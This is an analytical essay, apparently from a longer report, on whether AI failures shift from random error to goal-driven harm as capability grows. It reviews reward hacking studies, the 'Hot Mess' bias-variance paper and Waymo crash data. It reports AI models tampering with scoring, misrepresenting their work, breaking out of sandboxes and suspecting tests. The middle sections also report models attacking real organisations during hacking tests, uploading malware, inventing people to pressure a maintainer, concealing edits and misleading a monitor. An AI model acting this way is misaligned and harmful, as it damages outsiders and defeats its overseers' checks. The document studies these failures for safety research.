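Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to study systematically how reward hacking depends on capability. They built four simulated environments, each with a flawed reward (the proxy) and a true reward that measured what a designer would want. They made the programs acting in these environments more capable in four ways: larger networks, finer control over actions, more accurate observations and longer training. The more capable programs often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the less capable ones.

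One simulation had the program control some of the cars near a motorway junction. The true aim was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let traffic merge, while larger ones learned to block the slip road so that cars already on the motorway could drive fast. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 20 cars all drive at 70 km/h, the average is 70 km/h. If 18 drive at 100 km/h while two stand still on the slip road, the average rises to 90 km/h, even though those two never finish their journeys.

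Sometimes the true reward fell sharply once the program passed a certain level of capability and switched to a different strategy. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. This resembles Bostrom's argument, except that these programs had no plan to deceive anyone.

Training a program harder isn't the same as making it larger, and the two can have different effects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained language models to please an automatic judge that imperfectly imitated a better one. When they picked the best of many answers, the better judge's score followed the formula

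score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the model's answers from where they started, and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score climbs to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10, even though the imperfect judge likes the answers more and more. But the larger of the two models they trained didn't overdo it any more than the smaller one. Pan and colleagues' result is therefore a real danger rather than a law.

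### Cheating by language models

Unlike the boat-racing program that circled a lagoon, a language model usually knows what a race is, so its reward hacking is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the scoring or otherwise cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, compared with 0.7% of attempts at a larger set of ordinary software tasks. One likely reason is that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its conduct matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

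*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could therefore pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in one version, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones. However, on one set of tasks, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from more than 80% to about 1%.

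By contrast, comparisons within one company's models often show less reward hacking in newer models. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its new models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. OpenAI gave its models impossible coding tasks and reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that o3 misrepresented what it had done 47.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% for GPT-5. The companies ran these tests themselves and had a reason to publish improvements, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward hacking must increase as models become more capable.

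The two sets of findings can both be right. A more capable model will find more loopholes if developers do nothing, but developers who notice the problem can train against it, as they did with sycophancy. *ImpossibleBench* compares models that different companies had trained with different amounts of care, so it can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of training either.

The problem hasn't gone away in newer models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. That figure is second-hand, and without a matching figure for an earlier generation it doesn't establish a trend.

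Nobody seems to have published a test of reward hacking that uses the same tasks and scoring across many generations of models. NIST has run this kind of test for face recognition for years. The existing reward hacking tests are separate, and many compare only two or three models.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

All these studies count cases in which a model pursued the wrong thing, but they don't show what share of its total failure these cases make up. A model that fails at random may also be dangerous, but it isn't pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the proportions of random and goal-driven failure in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Most of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

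They began with an identity from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A model with an unwanted aim should fail consistently, in ways that serve that aim, while a model that is just incoherent should fail differently each time. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error, so it runs from 0% (perfectly consistent failure) to 100%.

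To see how the calculation works, take a question with four options, of which A is right, and ask a model the same question ten times. Write each reply as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that answers A four times and B six times has an average reply of (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Its squared bias is the squared distance between that average and the right answer:

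(1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72.

Each wrong reply is a squared distance of 2 from the right answer, so six wrong replies in ten give an average error of 1.2. Subtracting the squared bias of 0.72 leaves a variance of 0.48, so the error-incoherence is 0.48/1.2, or 40%. The table shows the same calculation for four invented models.

| Model | Replies A, B, C, D | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
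|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Torn | 4, 6, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| Scattered | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| Nearly right | 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

Torn and Scattered are wrong equally often, but Torn always makes the same mistake, so more of its error is bias. Of the four models, Nearly right is by far the best, but it has the highest error-incoherence.

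Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question. For their main multiple-choice results, they used a version of the calculation based on the logarithms of probabilities. The version in the table gave similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which range up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA and general knowledge questions from MMLU. They also repaired real software, and the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. Two attempts counted as consistent only if they failed the same tests. The researchers also asked models, for example, whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

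The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every task and every leading model tested. In one example, Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained this. They split the model's attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much less consistent but similarly accurate. By contrast, giving models a larger allowance for reasoning made most of them slightly more consistent.

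One possible reason is that small mistakes add up. If a model has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it will make at least one in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. Unless the model corrects the mistake, every later step builds on it.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but size had a mixed effect on how consistent those errors were. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy, so it is weak evidence.

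They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The experiment is neat, but its task is very different from an AI agent's work. The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. Those ranked as more intelligent also tended to be ranked as more incoherent, though this is evidence about people's impressions more than about how intelligence and incoherence are actually related.

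Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. For the Scattered model in the table, averaging four replies would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and leave the squared bias at 0.48, so error-incoherence would fall from 60% to 27%. This works best for questions, because an agent can't undo an action such as deleting a customer's files by averaging it with other attempts.

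Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, both halves of the split hypothesis need adjusting. Error-driven harm would remain a serious problem in very capable systems because people would give them longer and harder tasks, and goal-driven harm would be a smaller share of the total than Bostrom's argument implies.

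### Errors in the training goal

The paper itself contains an important reason for caution. Bias can arise in two ways. The model may fail to learn what its training rewarded, or the training may have rewarded the wrong thing. In symbols,

bias = b_learning + b_goal,

where b_learning is the average gap between the model's behaviour and the training goal, and b_goal is the gap between the training goal and what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe that b_goal was negligible in their tasks, since an exam question has a right answer and a model that picks it has done what everyone wanted. They worry that where the goal is badly specified, b_goal would come to dominate, because greater capability reduces the other two sources of error and leaves this one.

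Suppose a weak model has b_learning of 0.6, b_goal of 0.2 and variance of 0.36. Its total error is 0.8² + 0.36, or 1.00. A much stronger model has the same b_goal, but b_learning of 0.05 and variance of 0.02, so its total error is 0.25² + 0.02, or about 0.08. Even a perfect learner would have an error of 0.2², or 0.04, all of it from the badly specified goal. Total error therefore falls as the model improves, but a larger share of what remains comes from competently pursuing the wrong goal.

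Even this may be too hopeful, because it assumes b_goal stays the same. In the traffic simulation, the gap between the flawed reward and the true one hardly mattered until the program was capable enough to block the slip road. The bias-variance study therefore strengthens the case for research on reward hacking, as Hägele and colleagues also conclude.

### Objections to the study

The paper attracted several critical replies on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In one, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to measuring incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would be extremely incoherent by this measure, but RobertM doubts that this is a reason to think it won't pursue goals against our interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would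 count as perfectly coherent.

The table shows this. Stuck is useless and has an error-incoherence of 0%. For any model in the table that chooses only between the right answer and a single wrong answer, error-incoherence equals accuracy, so Torn scores 40% and Nearly right scores 90%. In that version of the calculation, the score can rise just because the model is right more often.

The share of failures that are purposeful can also fall while their number rises. Suppose a company gives an older agent 100 tasks and it fails at ten, five of them because it consistently pursued the wrong aim. The company then gives a newer agent 1,000 harder tasks and it fails at 100, 20 of them for that reason. The purposeful share has dropped from 50% to 20%, but the number of purposeful failures has risen from five to 20. However, Hägele and colleagues found that on a fixed set of questions, the bias of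 the Qwen3 models fell in absolute terms as the models grew.

Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that having RobertM's nearly perfect model would put us in a much better position. He also expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He has a point about thought experiments, which have no data. But a measurement predicts well only if it measures the right thing, and on that question the critics' argument is stronger.

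A system that hid its aims would answer exam questions correctly, leaving no error to divide into bias and variance, so the method would detect nothing wrong. RobertM complains that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, and we can indeed learn very little about them from questions with known answers. The questions about self-preservation are more relevant, but they rely on a model's own account of what it would do, and a schemer could lie.

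The measure can also make errors look more purposeful than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 still made pervasive errors of judgment in a biology exercise, such as overestimating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Such a habit would count as bias because the model errs in the same direction each time, even if it has no hidden aim.

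*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't establish the conclusion. That seems right even when comparing attempts at the same question, because a model may become inconsistent from reasoning for a long time, or it may reason for a long time because that attempt has already gone wrong. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about reasoning length but argues that "incoherence" combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

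The blog version drew more criticism than the paper. In it, Hägele and colleagues wrote that incoherence, rather than systematic misalignment, increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder. In the comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, someone who appears to be one of the authors agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. This criticism doesn't undermine the finding about longer tasks, which is good evidence that capable models remain error-prone on long tasks but weak evidence about whether any of them has a goal it would act on if it could.

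### Whether models break out when they can

Researchers can study that second problem more directly by giving successive models the same chance to break a rule. In 2026 Anthropic put models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

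Mythos 5.2 is clearly more capable than Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's June release and judged it roughly on trend. METR (2026) later called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5's generation, on tasks with checkable results. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that the new model is better at finding security flaws and less prone to escape. Propensity fell about 13-fold in five months while ability rose.

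This is the best evidence so far against the claim that goal-driven harm must rise with capability. Under the earlier formula for goal-driven harm, a 13-fold fall in propensity would cancel a 13-fold rise in the product of the success rate and the harm per success. That is a large reduction, but developers in the invented three-stage example needed an 800-fold one. The gap between 3.3% and 3.1% is too small to rank Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

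A model that leaves its sandbox may have no aim beyond finishing its task and treat the boundary as an obstacle. Its makers didn't want it to do that, so the behavior fits the definition of goal-driven harm. But it is closer to the cheating in the coding tests than to the patient scheming Bostrom describes, and training that stops the cheating might not prevent scheming.

A 3% rate isn't reassuring either. At the measured rate, an agent that ran 1,000 tasks in a similarly weak sandbox would break out in about 31 of them. Ordinary use would surely produce fewer violations, because the scenarios are designed to tempt the model.

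### When a model suspects a test

The sandbox results are less reassuring if the models suspected a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

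The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, but combining them gives a rough range for how much suspicion could hide. Of 1,000 runs, 960 would involve some suspicion, and the model would break out in 31. If suspicion made no difference, the model would break out in 3.1% of runs without suspicion. If it never broke out when suspicious, all 31 breakouts would fall among the other 40 runs, a rate of about 78%.

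The second possibility is extreme, and nothing suggests it is true. A sensible model in a contrived situation ought to consider that it might be in a test, which isn't the same as believing it. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, but Opus 5.5 broke out about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 did, so suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 39%. Some of the improvement could still come from models having learned to recognize tests, and the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

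Measuring only the suspicion that models state may also understate the problem, because a model can notice signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. It also acknowledges that dangerous abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, which happened in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

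Monitoring models as they work would avoid some of these difficulties, and many developers have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. But AISI reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Testers occasionally learn by accident how a model behaves towards real targets, as in the 2026 break-ins that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, but researchers can't plan a study around such accidents.

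### Why METR thought the risk was low

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) estimated a very low but not negligible risk that unwanted actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The August 2026 report covered models up to mid-July and rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. METR then reviewed that part of the report.

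In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess. Unlike Anthropic, they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

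Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, but it could have vetoed publication, so the review's criticism is easier to believe than praise would have been.

Their reasoning matters more for future models than for the ones they reviewed. Good alignment might keep a more capable system safe, but limited capability stops being a protection as models improve.

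As an invented example, suppose a model attempts something harmful in 3.1% of uses, and a later model's attempts succeed 100 times as often. To keep the number of successes the same, the developer would have to cut the rate of attempts to 0.031%. That cut would also be hard to verify. Testers would need about 9,700 runs without a single harmful attempt to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.031%, and those runs would be weak evidence if the model suspected a test in most of them.

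By the autumn, AI's limited capability was already offering less protection against harm. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's study of agents inside the four companies, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations in February and March 2026, but not to make them robust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, that AI would speed up AI research too much for people to manage. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

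## Agents that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI models from several companies attacked real organisations while developers or government testers were measuring the models' hacking skills. Nobody had asked the models to attack anyone outside the test. The cases are hard to classify as either error or intent, because most involved human mistakes, a false belief and considerable skill.

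The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Anthropic found four cases in its own testing. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in released products, as is usual in such tests.

### What the models did

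The earliest case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its practice target unreachable, identified the task as impossible and tried to end it. Another misconfiguration stopped the quit command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times, but it also broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its practice target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It attacked the company in four runs, and in the worst it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

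An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet. It ran tests to find out whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model then broke into an unrelated organisation's system, which it mistook for another contestant's target, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

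Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install code from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all run by security companies that scan new uploads. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

Mythos 5 also caused most of the trouble in a separate test, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Five other models took no unsanctioned actions in the remaining 44 runs.

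In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four cases. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's conduct in AISI's test to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

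Meta and Google have also confirmed cases. Meta's involved its model Muse Spark 1.1 and a misconfigured test by an outside company. Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), cites both as evidence that the problem affects several developers. The replays by AISI and Anthropic tested only Claude and OpenAI models, so they can't show what the Meta and Google models believed or how reckless they were.

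The table shows the answers to four questions about each of the other five cases. The answers in the last column are judgements, because nobody ran weaker models on the original tests under the same conditions.

| Case | Was there a human mistake? | Did the model hold a false belief? | Was it reckless? | Would a weaker model have done harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Open internet and a broken quit command | That the outside machine was part of the exercise | Yes, though it tried to quit | Quite possibly, since this was the oldest of the models |
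| Opus 4.7 | Open internet | That it had permission | Yes, it almost never checked | Possibly, if it could get into the company's site |
| Internal research model | Open internet and a target that shut down | That the internet was a replica | Partly, since it ran tests and later stopped | Less likely |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | Open internet | It said so, but the evidence is doubtful | Yes, severely | Unlikely, since publishing the software took about 1,400 actions |
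| Mythos 5, AISI | Faulty instructions in some runs and no live monitoring | It said so, but the evidence is doubtful | Yes, severely | It might have tried and failed |

### Whether a false belief explains the attacks

If a false belief caused an attack, correcting the belief should stop it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcripts from chosen points with altered evidence.

When asked during the attack, Opus 4.7 described the company as real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also described itself as authorised to be there. In unaltered replays, it continued to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. That figure was still about 67% when a record was added showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's mistake about permission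 therefore seems to have mattered a great deal.

Mythos 5's behavior in the PyPI attack is harder to excuse. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

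Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, varying the evidence that the internet was real. With stronger evidence, the model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, regardless of the evidence. It stopped uploading the software by the original route only when told bluntly that it was dealing with the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

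Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in the AISI case. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary of its work so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 facts indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then replayed the attack in a simulation. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three replays in 25.

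Those three look inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that a blunt statement always stopped the original plan, but the position of the warning may explain the difference. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A fact in a summary is easier for the model to override as it continues with its plan.

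Most of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested in replays also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. This result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what they said and what they did was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent for the rest. The replays counted preparing an attack as attacking, so the rates include attacks that were not completed.

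### Harm that needs both error and skill

The earlier model of total harm added error-driven and goal-driven harm as separate terms, but in these cases the error is part of the goal-driven term. How likely an agent is to attack outsiders depends on how often it wrongly treats an outside system as a permitted target, whether by mistake or through carelessness. Break-ins therefore become more common if agents' skill grows faster than their judgement. AISI's measurements suggest that hacking skill is growing quickly, so judgement would have to improve at a similar pace to prevent this.

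Greater capability doesn't seem to guarantee that a model will reason soundly about whether the people it affects are real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking a project's maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, and all of them favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though they had no access to the training data.

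The internal research model also made a mistake that a weaker system probably wouldn't have been sophisticated enough to make. It examined security certificates and network delays, then theorized that someone had copied the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed the model's deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

Better judgement or an easier way to stop could have prevented much of this. Anthropic replayed the moment when the research model lost its target, but let it end the task without penalty if it could justify doing so. The model stopped within four turns every time. Under the split hypothesis, this case was an error about the situation, which became dangerous because the model competently pursued a task that should have ended.

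### Whether newer models attack less

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The results went in opposite directions at the two companies:

| Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery, older models first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 7%; GPT-6 Astra: 32% |
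| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 8%; Mythos 5: 60%; Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |

The OpenAI results seem to fit the split hypothesis, since the more capable models took more unwanted actions. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of the exercise. The weaker models may therefore have held back partly because they were unable to go further. However, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

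Anthropic's later models attacked far less, as they did in the sandbox tests. But they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment.

Training experiments give some independent reason to think that at least part of this behavior came from training rather than capability. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, such as rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it, which the company now calls a mistake. In a later comparison, Anthropic trained two versions from the same half-finished model. The one with more of these exercises averaged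 about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. The difference is modest, and the test used a small set of scenarios.

### Accident, misalignment or faulty testing

In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking practice targets. McKerchar took a similar view on behalf of the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. In an earlier case, an OpenAI test agent had got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. McKerchar had called that case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he thought the same lessons applied to Anthropic's cases.

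By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation to blame biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, though it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Others attribute the break-ins more to the tests themselves. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that the hacks wouldn't have happened without prompting, and the testers had indeed told the models to break into something. AISI also accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. But agents also broke those limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

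These explanations are compatible. A properly isolated network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases, and a more careful model would have stopped when it encountered signs of real people. The accident explanation is most convincing for Opus 4.6, which kept trying to quit, and least convincing for Mythos 5, which mostly carried on after researchers corrected the supposed misunderstanding.

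Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's actions afterwards. In the PyPI case, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled it. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three cases Anthropic tested, so the same attack is much less likely in ordinary use.

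### How far a few cases can go

These incidents show that capable models can break into real systems without being told to, but not how often this would happen elsewhere. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found that six led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned action in about one run in 12. The gap reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models, because AISI gave its agents open internet access and a very hard task.

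Single outcomes can also mislead. The research model stopped when it came to a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original stop had looked like good judgement, and in July Anthropic had described stopping unprompted in this way as the behaviour it most wanted to see.

Replays provide larger numbers, but they are simulated, so a model that says its target is fake is right. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, but never while stating that both the systems and the people were real. Mythos 5.1 took such an action in 33% of runs, compared with 0.3% in AISI's scenarios. However, Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Neither percentage predicts how often this would happen in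 real use, but Mythos 5 was the worst of the models compared in both tests.

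## Incident records and crash statistics from deployed systems

Records from real use avoid the artificial conditions of tests, but few of them include how much the system was used. Without that, a count of accidents can't show whether a technology is becoming safer. Driverless taxis are unusual among AI systems because both their crash counts and the miles they have driven are public.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

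Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and must report its crashes, including minor ones, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) uses these reports to study 56.7 million miles of driving up to January 2025. The researchers work for Waymo, but their study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and relies on crash data that others can check.

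Researchers compared Waymo's crashes with police records for human drivers of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

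Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent. The table shows the number of injury crashes for the six types most common among human drivers.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
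|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Lateral crash between vehicles, such as a sideswipe | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Crashes are counted regardless of fault, so the total includes those in which a human driver runs into the back of a Waymo car, which Waymo's software can do little to prevent.

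Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, which is 90% fewer. Against the Phoenix benchmark of 1.95, the same San Francisco record would be only 66% fewer. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it.

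Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark also excludes motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Another limitation is that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study that addresses the problem of old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than drivers of recent cars. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers.

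Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers yet. American drivers average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so they would have about three over the distance Waymo has driven. One or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the result.

### More crashes but fewer per mile

The split hypothesis compares a weaker AI system with a stronger one, not a machine with people. Waymo combines the results for all its software versions, but two of its published totals allow a rough comparison over time. When its cars had driven 71.1 million miles, they had been in 34 crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The latest rate, 0.29 per million miles, implies about 79 such crashes over 271.3 million miles. That leaves 45 crashes in the later 200.2 million miles:

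- earlier miles: 34 / 71.1 = 0.48 crashes per million miles
- later miles: 45 / 200.2 = 0.22 crashes per million miles

The number of crashes rose by about a third from the earlier period to the later one, but the rate fell by more than half, so the counts alone are a misleading measure of safety. A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Better software may not explain all of it, because Waymo also expanded to new cities and sometimes revises its methods. Still, the fall fits the claim that capability reduces harm from errors.

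Wider use of Waymo's cars would increase injury crashes only if the cars drove more than 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced, because human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile. Waymo's website puts the break-even point at an 80% increase in driving, which is much too low, since these crash rates imply a 460% increase.

### Driver-assistance systems

A driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and take over when it fails. Like Bainbridge's industrial operators, drivers find it harder to keep watching the longer the system works without failing. Some may also take more risks on purpose, as Peltzman suggested.

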